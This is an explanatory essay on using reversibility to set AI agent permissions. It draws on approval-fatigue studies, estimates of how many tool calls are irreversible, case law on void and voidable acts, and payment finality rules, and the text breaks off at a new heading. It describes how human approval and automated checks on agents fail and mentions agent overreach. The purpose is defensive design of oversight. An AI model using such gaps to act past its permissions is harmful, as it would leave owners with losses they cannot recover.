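# Legal and institutional reversibility in AI agent permissions

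## What is an agent permission, and why does it matter whether an action can be undone?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to take actions for a person or organisation, such as sending payments, placing orders, filing forms and publishing text. An agent permission is a rule that sets which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden. Designers often base these rules on reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo the action. For example, an agent may be allowed to edit a document unsupervised but have to ask before deleting a database.

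The test works fairly well for files, where restoring a saved copy usually undoes the change. It is much harder to apply once an action has legal or institutional effects. A bookkeeper can change a ledger entry back in seconds, but the recipient still has the payment it records. A customer with a clear right to a refund may never collect it from a bankrupt seller.

There is no single agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished the task or needs a person's input.

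### One invoice, from instruction to payment

Suppose an office manager types "pay this supplier's invoice" to an agent with access to the company's mailbox, accounting software and bank. The agent's language model only produces text, so it cannot move money itself. Instead, it can write a tool call, which is a structured request that names a program and gives the details the program needs, such as the payee, account number, amount and date. Software around the model receives the request, checks it against the permissions, passes it to the program and returns the result, which the model uses to work out its next request.

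Paying the invoice might take six tool calls. The agent opens the email and reads the invoice, then looks up the supplier and the matching purchase order. It creates a draft payment in the accounting software and submits it to the bank, which executes the transfer. It then marks the invoice as paid in the ledger and emails the supplier to say the money has been sent. If the agent has picked the wrong supplier, the office manager can delete the draft and correct the ledger, but can't reverse the transfer or the email in the same way, because someone outside the company now holds the money or has read the message.

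In Anthropic's consumer apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. A cautious office manager would let the agent read, look up and draft, but would require approval for the submission to the bank. An approval gate is the point where a tool call waits for a person or another program to allow it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks, in which rules that block come first, then rules that allow, and a person decides whatever remains. Under that order, a payment tool that no rule covers needs a person's approval.

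The same invoice could stop for approval six times or not at all, depending on how much human involvement is required. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes four levels. At the strictest level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its work later.

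### The argument for sorting actions by reversibility

Asking the user to approve every step is slow, and it protects them only if they read the requests. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, initially asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

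A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most prompts concern routine, harmless commands. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 provides better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they understood to be a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the command in one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published these numbers to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were also not protecting their own projects, so they may have tired faster than owners would. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to reconcile with the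 idea that human approval offers steady protection.

Programmers describe the same thing in their own work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

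Writing the rules in advance does not obviously solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants who could set standing rules mostly chose "ask", which left the decisions until the agent was about to act. Salerno and colleagues report that these participants' rules stopped less overreach than either case-by-case approval or automated review. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial products and found that AI guardrails tended to be the only alternative to constant requests.

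People have limited attention for reviewing an agent's work, but they do have some. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, compared with 39% of the agent's plans. The case for reversibility is that people should focus their attention on actions that can't be undone. If an agent rewrites the wrong paragraph, the user can restore the old version and lose only a few minutes. Checking every edit beforehand would take more work than repairing the few that go wrong. An action that nobody can undo has to be checked first, and reviewers will be fresher for that check if they haven't had to approve harmless edits.

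Claude Code already works partly this way. It allows edits inside the user's project folder without a check, because version control (software that keeps earlier versions of every file) lets the user review them later. IMDA takes a similar position. It calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk, and advises organisations to require human approval at checkpoints such as "high-stakes or irreversible actions".

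That "or" matters because permanently losing a scratch file harms nobody, while an action that can be compensated for later may do serious damage in the meantime, as *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out. Reversibility therefore has to be considered together with how bad a mistake would be, and the approval-gate pattern described above sorts actions by both.

The argument also depends on the permission system knowing, before a call runs, which actions someone can undo, though people who use the argument seldom state this. The system may not know this even for actions inside a computer. One cause of dangerous actions that Anthropic lists is an honest mistake about reach, where an agent assumes that a shared resource is a test copy or that someone else's branch of code is its own. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, found that its automated check could not judge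 some commands from their text alone, because whether a script is safe to run depends on what it contains.

In those cases, the missing fact is at least in a file or system that software can inspect. Whether the payment of the supplier's invoice can be undone depends on the bank's rules, the contract with the supplier, and whether the recipient has already spent the money. A system can't learn any of this from the name of a payment tool. If it wrongly classes a transfer as reversible, it removes the prompt from the one call that needed it.

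### How many agent actions are irreversible?

The main measurement comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which customers use to build Claude into their own products. Of these calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and the study's example was an email to a customer.

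"Appeared" is the right word because Claude made the judgements, classifying each call from its context, including the customer's instructions and the conversation so far. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, but they validated the classifications against internal data where they could. In that validation, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes saw a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as an upper bound. It is less clear whether the 0.8% is too high or too low. A conversation about an invoice will rarely mention whether the bank can recall the transfer, so a model that reads only the conversation has to guess.

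Claude also viewed each call on its own, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. This is a serious limitation for studying reversibility. For example, an agent might change a supplier's bank details in the accounting software, which anyone with access can change back. But if the company's automatic payments go out that night, the money goes to the new account, even though no call in the agent's record looks irreversible.

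The overall figure of 0.8% irreversible calls also depends on the mix of work in the sample. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and sampling by call gives extra weight to long chains of small steps, so an agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that wires money once. Cosmic, a software vendor, reads Anthropic's chart as showing that finance and accounting made up 4.0% of calls. At that share, anywhere from zero to 20% of financial calls could have been irreversible, with the upper limit reached if every irreversible call in the sample was financial (0.8 divided by 4.0). Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were real or simulated. The company also notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, whereas a programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

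The data behind Anthropic's 0.8% figure run from late 2025 to early 2026, and Anthropic does not appear to have published an update. A newer, related study from the UK AI Security Institute, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of tool packages able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and high-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the general pattern predicted. Downloads do not show how often a tool is called, and many of these packages may sit unused, but the trend is away from the harmless reading and searching that keeps an average low.

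In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi used draft labels to place 115 of 536 tools, or 21.5%, in their least reversible class. This is consistent with the 0.8% figure because it measures the share of available tools, not how often agents use them. An agent may call a search tool a thousand times for each time it deletes anything.

Financial firms have moved past experiments with AI. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites the bank BNY, which reports more than 125 live AI uses on its internal platform, and DBS, where agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Drafting an assessment is very different from moving money, so these cases show adoption more than exposure. Willingness to give agents autonomy is also not rising everywhere. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey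 of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, was 75% in July 2026 and 56% in August.

### What 0.8% means for a busy agent

If the figure is accurate, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day makes eight irreversible ones, or 2,920 a year. A person who spent ten seconds reviewing every call would need two hours and 47 minutes a day. Reviewing only the irreversible calls is attractive because it would take 80 seconds a day at the same pace, so the person could spend several minutes on each instead.

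The eight irreversible calls may also cause most of the harm. Suppose the agent gets 1% of both kinds of call wrong. It then averages 9.92 reversible mistakes a day and 0.08 irreversible ones, or one irreversible mistake every twelve or thirteen days. Suppose also that a reversible mistake costs $5 of someone's time and an irreversible one costs $5,000, roughly the size of a modest invoice paid to the wrong company. The expected daily loss is $49.60 from reversible mistakes and $400 from irreversible ones, so 0.8% of the calls account for 89% of the loss. At equal error rates, the irreversible calls account for half the loss when an irreversible mistake costs 124 times as much as a reversible one (992 divided by 8). The dollar amounts are invented, but a ratio of 124 is plausible when comparing the cost of restoring a file with that of losing a payment.

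The result depends heavily on the hidden premise. If the true share were 2%, the agent would make 20 irreversible calls a day, and a system that recognised only eight would allow the other twelve without asking. At the costs above, those twelve would lose the company an average of $600 a day, more than all the other mistakes in the first calculation combined.

The average also doesn't describe any particular agent. An agent that only paid invoices, as in the office manager's example, would send something out of the company in two of the six calls it made for each invoice. If a reviewer had to approve each of those calls, 100 invoices a day would produce 200 prompts, and the reviewer would go back to clicking without reading. To reduce the number of prompts, the company would have to know which payments it could recover.

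## In what different senses can an action be undone?

Whether a company can recover a payment depends on what it counts as recovery: a corrected ledger, a legal claim to the money or the money itself.

An action is physically reversible if someone can put the changed object, record or data back as it was. It is legally reversible if a law, a contract or an institution's rules let someone cancel its effects. It is practically reversible if a reversal is likely to succeed in time and at a bearable cost.

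### Physical, legal and practical reversibility

An English divorce case shows how far a record can differ from its legal effect. In the High Court case *Williams v Williams* (2024), a solicitors' firm used the government's online portal to apply for a final divorce order on 3 October 2023. A member of staff had opened the wrong client's file and missed the couple's names on several screens, including a confirmation screen. The system granted the order 21 minutes later. The firm noticed the mistake after two days and asked the court to set the order aside, and a deputy district judge signed an order that purported to do so.

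That second order appeared on the portal, so the record showed the divorce as cancelled. But the judge had acted without formal notice to the husband, who spent months unsure whether he was married. In April 2024 the president of the Family Division, Sir Andrew McFarlane, set aside the second order and left the divorce in place. According to the Law Gazette, he said that a final order made without procedural irregularity "should stand for all the world".

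A legal right to reversal can also be worth very little. Suppose an agent pays $5,000 to the wrong company, which has a clear duty to return it. If suing would cost $1,500 and has a 40% chance of recovering the full amount, the right is worth $500 on average (0.4 × $5,000 − $1,500). At a 30% chance, it is worth nothing. Conversely, a business sometimes agrees to cancel something that the customer had no right to cancel.

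The examples below are invented.

| What the agent does | Physically reversible? | Legally reversible? | Practically reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders shoes from a shop that accepts returns for 30 days | Yes | Yes, under the shop's terms | Yes |
| Accepts a legal settlement, then resets its status to "pending" in the company's database | Yes, for the database entry | No, the settlement binds the company | No |
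| Pays a deposit to a fake landlord, who vanishes | Yes, an equal sum could come back | Yes, the tenant can claim it | No, there is nobody to collect from |
| Books a non-refundable room at a hotel that cancels for anyone who phones the same day | Yes, the room is still empty | No | Yes |
| Hires a fraudulent builder, who knocks down a garden wall | No | Yes, the owner can cancel the contract | Only in part, since the wall is gone |
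| Sends a customer's ten boxes of printer paper for shredding | No | No, but the customer can claim the price | No, but identical boxes arrive the next day |
| Deletes the only copy of a wedding video | No | No | No |

### Restoration, compensation and nullification

An action can be undone in three senses. Restoration brings back the earlier state. Compensation is a further act that makes up for an effect without removing it, such as supplying replacement boxes of paper. Nullification removes an act's legal effect, whether or not anything physical changes. The answers for the paper and the wedding video are the same in all three senses, but the owner of the paper has hardly lost anything.

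The law of disputes between countries defines these unusually clearly. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body that drafts international law, calls restoration "restitution" and distinguishes two forms. Material restitution includes handing back a ship or releasing a prisoner. "Juridical" restitution changes a legal situation, for example by annulling a law, and so is a kind of nullification. Some cases need both. In 1933 an international court ordered Czechoslovakia to return property to a Hungarian university in its earlier condition and free from any measure of transfer or compulsory administration, so Czechoslovakia had to lift those measures as well as hand over the property.

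Under the Commission's rules, a state that has done wrong must make restitution unless this is materially impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. Difficulty alone does not excuse the state. An agent's permissions need a different standard, because difficulty matters a great deal to an owner who may have to recover the money. The Commission's preference for restitution also doesn't apply to everyday commerce, where English and American courts usually award money.

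Even full restoration can leave a loss. A company that gets its van back after a month has still lost a month of deliveries. The Commission considered defining restitution as a return to the situation that would have existed without the wrongful act, which would cover those deliveries. It chose a return to the situation before the act, partly to avoid a hypothetical inquiry. The same definition suits a permission system, which can check whether the van is back but not what it would have earned. The lost deliveries then count separately, as residue.

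Research on agents tends to merge these categories. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions by their effect on the state of the world and does not treat legal reversibility separately. Its two examples of compensation are sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. Cancelling the ticket ends a contract, but sending a correction leaves the first email in the recipient's inbox and does not remove any legal effect it had.

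### Void and voidable acts

Lawyers also distinguish between void acts, which never had legal effect, and voidable acts, which have effect until someone cancels them. One side can cancel a voidable contract, usually because the other side deceived or pressured them. Lawyers call this rescission.

The difference between a void and a voidable sale matters most when the goods have passed to someone else. Suppose a fraudster buys a car with a worthless cheque and resells it to a buyer who knows nothing of the fraud. If the first sale was void, the fraudster never owned the car, so the original owner can usually claim it from the innocent buyer. If the first sale was voidable, the fraudster owned the car until the original owner cancelled the sale, and an innocent buyer who paid before then keeps it.

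The Court of Appeal's decision in *Car & Universal Finance Company Ltd v Caldwell* (1963) depended on a gap of two days. On the evening of 12 January 1960, Mr Caldwell handed his Jaguar to a man named Norris for £10 in cash and a cheque for £965. The next morning the bank told him that the cheque was worthless, and he went straight to the police and asked the Automobile Association to help find the car. Norris had already disappeared, and that same day he sold the car to a dealer who knew of the defect in his title. On 15 January, two days after Caldwell went to the police, the dealer sold it to a finance company that bought in good faith.

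Normally an owner has to tell the other side that the contract is over. The court made an exception because Norris had deliberately made himself impossible to reach. It held that Caldwell had cancelled the sale on 13 January by doing everything he could to get the car back. If he had waited until the 16th, the finance company would have owned the car.

Protecting the later buyer leaves the original owner with the loss, though the owner did nothing wrong either. The usual argument for doing so is that people could not safely buy second-hand goods if an unknown earlier owner might always reclaim them. Lord Justice Sellers accepted that an innocent party would lose whichever way the court decided, and suggested that Parliament might divide such losses. He had little sympathy for this finance company, which had apparently never seen the car and had hired it to someone who may not have existed.

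Resale is one way to lose the power to cancel a contract. Standing (2015), a lawyer writing about a dispute over a car's age, lists the others as affirming the contract, letting too much time pass, and being unable to return what changed hands. Continuing to use the goods after learning of the fraud can count as affirming. An agent that discovers a problem with delivered goods and keeps using them could therefore end its owner's right to return them.

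Whether an act is void or voidable may depend on details that look trivial. In the House of Lords' *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003), a fraudster had obtained a car on credit by posing as a real person, Mr Patel, and then sold it to Norman Hudson. The judges held by three to two that the credit agreement was void, so Hudson lost. If the fraudster had used his own name and lied about his finances, the agreement would have been voidable and Hudson could have kept the car. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, called this distinction unconvincing. In line with his view, the New York State Senate's *Power to Transfer; Good Faith Purchase of Goods; "Entrusting"*, a section of the state's commercial code, lets a good-faith buyer keep delivered goods even if the first seller was wrong about who the purchaser was. An agent's log of the sale could therefore look identical in London and New York even though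 the buyer's right to keep the goods differs.

Calling an act void doesn't undo what people have done because of it. As Lord Nicholls put it, "Fraud can destroy legal rights; it cannot destroy facts". Courts sometimes leave a defective act in place for this reason. McFarlane's judgment in *Williams* discusses an earlier case in which a couple's divorce rested on a false claim that they had been separated for two years. Both had remarried by the time the error was discovered. The court held that the divorce was voidable but let it stand, because cancelling it would have called two new marriages into question.

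### Six questions about any action

"Reversible" and "irreversible" leave out most of what Caldwell needed to know on the morning of 13 January. Six questions give a fuller description.

| Question | Caldwell's car |
|---|---|
| Who holds the power to undo the action? | Caldwell, because Norris had deceived him |
| Within what window? | Until he affirmed the sale, delayed too long, or an innocent buyer acquired the car, which happened two days later |
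| At what cost? | A lawsuit that reached the Court of Appeal in December 1963 |
| With what chance of success? | Uncertain, since Norris had vanished and no reported case had settled whether an owner could cancel without telling the buyer |
| With what residue? | Nearly four years of dispute, during which another company seems to have hired the car out |
| What will third parties have done meanwhile? | A dealer and two finance companies bought the car in turn |

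Who can undo an action, how long they have, and how likely they are to succeed all depend on one another. Third parties can cut short the time available to undo an action, which lowers the chance of success. The person who can undo an action may also not be the person who needs it undone. For example, an agent's owner may urgently want a mistaken payment back when only the recipient can agree to return it.

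The answers also change over time. Caldwell's power to cancel was worth far more on the 13th than it would have been on the 16th, though nothing about the original sale had changed. A fixed label that a developer attaches to a tool when building it cannot reflect such changes.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent sends a message to the wrong person and then deletes it. If nobody has opened it, deletion may remove every effect that matters. If the recipient has read it, they still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore count an action as exactly restorable only if no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state, a full record of the earlier state exists, and whoever wants to restore that state can do so without anyone else's help. A court might later forbid the recipient to use what they read, which would limit the remaining effects but not remove them. The reversal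 window in this case ends when the recipient opens the message, and the sender may never learn when that was.

A missed deadline is harder to classify because there is no action to reverse. If an agent fails to renew an insurance policy by Friday, the insurer may agree to backdate the cover. The consequence is then reversible, and the insurer holds the power to reverse it. The International Law Commission counts an omission as a wrongful act, and a description of reversibility should cover omissions too. Permission systems have trouble catching omissions because they check tool calls, and an agent that fails to renew makes no call. An approval gate can also cause a missed deadline, if the agent submits the renewal on Friday afternoon and nobody approves it until Monday.

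Small actions that are each reversible can be irreversible together. Suppose an agent sends mistaken $50 refunds to 400 customers. The company can cancel any refund within ten working days, but an employee must first spend 20 minutes on the phone with the customer. An employee can easily reverse one refund, but can make only 240 calls in ten eight-hour days, so the company loses the other 160 refunds, or $8,000. A system that judged each refund separately would class all 400 as reversible and be wrong about 160 of them. Under the Commission's rules, too, several acts can together amount to one wrongful act. A permission system therefore has to count the reversals already pending when it judges how hard the next action would be to reverse.

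### Irreparable harm

A court faces a version of this problem when a party to a lawsuit asks it to order or forbid something before it has decided the case. The court has to consider what would happen if the early order turned out to be wrong. One factor US courts weigh is irreparable harm, which is harm that money cannot adequately repair later.

A dispute over medical research grants shows how the test works. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, ended many grants. Researchers and several states sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts ruled the terminations unlawful. The government asked for a stay, which would have suspended the ruling while it appealed. The court refused, finding that a stay would irreparably harm the plaintiffs, whose health research was at stake.

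The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result for the grants by five votes to four in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), mainly because such claims probably belonged in a different court. The majority also found that the government faced irreparable harm. Losing money does not usually qualify, the Court explained, but it does if the funds "cannot be recouped". The plaintiffs had not said they would repay the grants if they lost, and their argument that they couldn't continue their research without the money made it hard to believe that they could repay it.

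The majority asked whether the government was likely to get its money back, rather than whether it would have a right to repayment. That is very close to asking about practical reversibility, and an agent's owner should ask the same question about a payment to an unfamiliar supplier.

In other respects the legal test differs from all three senses. It concerns harm, so a physically irreversible act may cause no irreparable harm, as with the shredded printer paper. Leaking a trade secret may do irreparable harm even if the agent deletes the file within a minute. Courts also compare the harm from acting with the harm from waiting. The plaintiffs' brief, APHA (2025), argued that delays to medical research would cause deaths, and that this far outweighed the risk that the government might not recover all its money. Permission systems usually treat waiting as the safe choice, but in the NIH case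 each side had evidence that the outcome the other wanted would do lasting damage.

A court also hears from both sides before it decides, and can require evidence about their finances. A permission system has to judge most calls in seconds and can't question the recipient of the payment. The legal test is therefore more useful for deciding what the system should check than for working out how it could get that information.

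### Is anything ever fully reversible?

One objection is that nothing can be completely undone. Restoring a file takes time and electricity, and a log records that the file changed. If every effect counts, every action is irreversible, and the word is useless for deciding what an agent may do.

The objection is correct about actions described without limits, so a claim of reversibility should say which effects count and for whom. For example, "this edit is reversible" can be completed as "the office manager can restore the text of this draft until someone else starts working on it," which someone can test. Waghmare and Sufi specified which effects counted in their experiments. When they checked whether a database had returned to its earlier state, they compared its structure and contents and ignored how the file was laid out on disk.

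The NIH dispute shows why we need to specify for whom an action is reversible. The government's *Time Sensitive Motion for Stay Pending Appeal and Immediate Administrative Stay* (2025) relies on an earlier Supreme Court ruling that the government was "unlikely to recover the grant funds once they are disbursed", while grant recipients could sue for any money wrongly withheld. On that view, paying was irreversible for the government and withholding was reversible for the researchers. That is plausible if only the money counts, but a laboratory that has to abandon a clinical study halfway through may be unable to recover the study even if it wins its lawsuit.

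Deciding which effects count when judging whether an action can be undone is itself a judgement, and a careless or self-interested designer could make almost anything look reversible by leaving out the people it hurts. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state, but the other person's row was lost. Someone who checked only whether the agent's changes had been reversed would have judged both reversals perfect.

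Similarly, if the agent sends the payment for the supplier's invoice to the wrong company and that company returns the money three weeks later, the office manager's bank balance is back where it was, but the supplier has still waited three weeks for its money.

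## When is a transfer of money final?

The mistaken invoice payment is final for the banks once they have settled with each other, and neither can then withdraw it. The law may still require the company that received the money by mistake to pay back the same amount.

### From instruction to settlement

A bank transfer begins when the agent instructs the company's bank to pay $5,000 to a particular account. American law calls this instruction a payment order. The bank usually accepts the order by carrying it out, which means sending a matching order to the next bank in the chain. In clearing, the banks exchange the details and work out what they owe each other. In settlement, they pay each other, normally by moving money between their accounts at a central bank.

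Some systems settle every payment separately. Others collect payments into batches and settle only the difference, which is called netting. If Bank A's customers send $10 million to Bank B's customers in a day, and $9 million goes the other way, Bank A pays Bank B $1 million.

Netting shows why banks need finality, a point after which nobody can revoke a payment under the system's rules. Suppose Bank A could withdraw a $2 million payment after the banks had settled. Its customers would have sent only $8 million, so Bank B would have to return the $1 million it had just received and pay another $1 million. In a system with dozens of banks, one withdrawal could change what many of them owed, and a bank that had already lent out the money might be unable to pay.

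The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive, adopted in 1998, prevents this. Each payment system sets a moment after which no one may revoke a transfer order. But the Directive's preamble preserves any right to recover the money on grounds such as fraud or a technical error, as long as the claim does not revoke the order or undo the netting. The wrong company may therefore have to return the $5,000 in a new payment, while the first one stands.

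American rules make the same separation. The Federal Reserve Board's regulation *Collection of Checks and Other Items by Federal Reserve Banks* also covers the central bank's wire system, Fedwire, and its instant payment service, FedNow. The official commentary calls the credit that a bank receives through FedNow "final and irrevocable", but adds that the payment does not waive a Federal Reserve Bank's right to recover money under the law of mistake, or affect other people's claims on the funds. An agent that reads "final" in a payment system's documentation can therefore conclude that the banks won't unwind the transfer, but it still doesn't know whether the recipient may keep the money.

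### Cancelling a payment order

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law for commerce that US states have adopted with variations. Its section 4A-211 covers the cancellation of payment orders, mostly for transfers between businesses. New York's version, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (New York State Senate, 2025), makes cancellation harder at each stage.

The sender can cancel a payment order without giving a reason if the notice reaches the bank early enough to give it a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. If the bank and its customer use a security procedure, the cancellation must pass it too, unless the bank agrees otherwise. An agent that holds credentials for sending payments but not for cancelling them may therefore be unable to cancel an order before the bank accepts it.

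The length of the window depends partly on how the company schedules its payments. If the agent asks for immediate payment, the bank may accept the order within moments. If it asks on Monday for payment on Tuesday, the office manager has until the bank acts on Tuesday to notice the wrong name. An order that the bank never accepts lapses at the end of the fifth business day after it was due.

Once a bank has accepted a payment order, the sender can cancel it only if the bank agrees or a rule of the payment system allows it without the bank's agreement. Even if the bank agrees, it may be unable to stop the transfer. If it has already sent its own order to the next bank, it has to cancel that order too, and the next bank may refuse.

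The sender's reasons start to matter when the order reaches the recipient's bank and that bank accepts it. From then on, a cancellation is effective only if the order was unauthorised or resulted from one of three mistakes by a sender:

- The order duplicated an earlier one.
- It paid someone who was not entitled to payment from the payer.
- It paid more than the recipient was entitled to.

These conditions apply in addition to the need for the bank's agreement or a system rule, and no system rule can relax them. Paying the wrong company meets the second condition. Suppose instead that the office manager, short of cash, had told the agent to hold a genuine invoice that was already due, and the agent paid it anyway. The supplier was entitled to the money, the amount was right and nobody had paid the invoice before. Unless the order counts as unauthorised, which is a separate question, the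 two banks could not cancel it under this section even if both wanted to. The company would have to ask the supplier to return the money as a favour.

A successful cancellation nullifies the acceptance, so nobody has any right or obligation based on it. But the recipient may already have the money, and under the section, the recipient's bank can recover it from its customer only to the extent that the law of mistake and restitution allows. A bank that agrees to cancel therefore risks refunding the sender and then failing to recover the money from its own customer, which gives it a reason to refuse.

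Unless an agreement or system rule provides otherwise, the sender must also cover the bank's losses and expenses from the attempted cancellation, including reasonable lawyers' fees, whether or not it works. If the bank spends $800 on a lawyer and the wrong company keeps the $5,000, the office manager's employer has lost $5,800. It would therefore be unwise to let an agent request cancellations freely.

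### Wires, batches, instant payments and blockchains

The company could send the same $5,000 in several ways, and its chance of getting the money back would depend on the method. No recovery rates are given in the rules, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on what the rules say.

| Method | Window | Power to undo | Likely outcome after an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire transfer | Free until the bank accepts the order; after that, by request | The banks, if they agree and the mistake qualifies | Good if the recipient cooperates, uncertain if not |
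| US batch transfer (ACH) | Five banking days after settlement | The sender or its bank, for listed errors | Good while the money is still in the account |
| Instant payment (FedNow) | Almost none to cancel; 60 days to ask for a return | The recipient's bank | Depends on whether the bank and its customer agree |
| Blockchain transfer | Until the network confirms it | Whoever controls the receiving address | Poor unless the recipient is known and willing |

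The Automated Clearing House, or ACH, moves batches of wages, bills and supplier payments between American banks. It is the only method in the table that lets the sender pull money back after settlement without the recipient's consent. Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, requires a reversal to reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement (*Reversals and Enforcement*). The permitted reasons include a duplicate payment, a wrong recipient and a wrong amount. In 2021 Nacha added some date errors, such as a credit dated later than intended.

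This power can still fail in practice. Stockman Bank's *Reversals*, a guide for the bank's customers, explains that the payee must be notified of a reversal but doesn't have to authorise it. But the receiving bank doesn't have to process a reversal that would overdraw the payee's account, or one sent to a closed account. A fraudster can therefore defeat a five-day right of reversal by emptying the account on the first day, and even an honest recipient may have already spent the money on rent.

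Reversing a payment can also harm someone. If a company reverses wages because it couldn't fund them, employees may lose money they have already spent. Nacha prohibits this, and the receiving bank may return an improper reversal. A wilful or reckless breach that involves at least 500 entries, or several entries totalling at least $500,000, counts as egregious and can lead to a fine of up to $500,000. A tool that reverses payments therefore needs its own permission.

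When a reversal is unavailable, the sender's bank can still ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the recipient's bank can refuse. Nacha (2024) widened this procedure to cover requests made for any reason, and since April 2025 the recipient's bank has had to report its decision or the status of the request within ten banking days.

FedNow sends payments in seconds and relies from the start on requests to get money back. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) advise the sender's bank to ask for the money back within 60 calendar days of settlement, although this limit doesn't apply to reports of fraud. The recipient's bank can return all the money, return part of it, refuse or investigate. The procedures recommend an answer by midnight on the next business day, or within ten business days if the bank needs to investigate.

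The one check on an incoming payment is that the recipient's bank can tell the Federal Reserve it needs more time before accepting, if it has reasonable cause to believe that its customer is not entitled to the money. This helps with suspected fraud or sanctions violations. It rarely helps a payer who has made an ordinary mistake, because a $5,000 payment to an honest company looks normal to the recipient's bank.

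SEPA Instant, the equivalent scheme for euro payments, also delivers money within seconds, and the sender's bank again has to ask for a mistaken payment back. In both systems, most of the protection has to come before the payment.

In a payee-name check, the payer's bank compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account before sending the money, and warns the payer if they differ. Banks in the UK and the EU now offer these checks on many transfers. The checks catch mistyped numbers, which matters because some systems send payments by number alone. For example, a Federal Reserve Bank may rely on the number that identifies the receiving bank even if the order names a different bank, unless it knows of the mismatch. It has no duty to look for one.

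A name check would not have helped the office manager, because the agent picked the wrong supplier from the company's records, and that supplier's name and account number matched. The check also can't detect a duplicate payment, an excessive amount or an invoice that nobody should have paid.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, usually with no bank in charge. Once the network confirms a bitcoin transfer, no operator can cancel it, and only someone with the secret key to the receiving address can send the coins back. If the agent mistypes the address and nobody holds the key, the coins are lost. This finality may matter more as agents start to pay each other. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Freshfields, suggests that financial institutions consider whether they must accept payment methods suited to rapid transactions between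 agents, such as stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens designed to match the value of a currency.

### Reimbursement without recovery

A payer can also get money back without anyone reversing the payment. In the UK, if a fraudster tricks a consumer into sending a bank transfer, the consumer's payment provider must reimburse them in most cases. The consumer can be compensated in full even if the fraudster still has the money. Freshfields explains that the sending and receiving providers split the cost equally, up to a cap of £85,000.

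The rule covers only fraud, so a payer who mistakenly pays an honest company can't use it. The payer may not know at first whether the recipient was dishonest, and therefore whether the rule applies. When an agent pays £5,000 to the wrong account, its owner could have a claim against the bank if a fraudster arranged the mistake, but only against the recipient if the agent misread a line.

The rules are less clear when a fraudster deceives the agent and the owner never sees the payment. Freshfields found no guidance on who bears the loss when a fraudulent payment passes through an agent, or when an agent exceeds its spending limit. The firm suggests that regulators might apply the existing fraud rule by analogy. That would be generous to consumers but could be very expensive for banks, since an agent can authorise many payments before anyone notices a problem. Consumer authorisation rules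 and card chargebacks also raise questions about who gave the agent permission.

### McKenzie's case against finality

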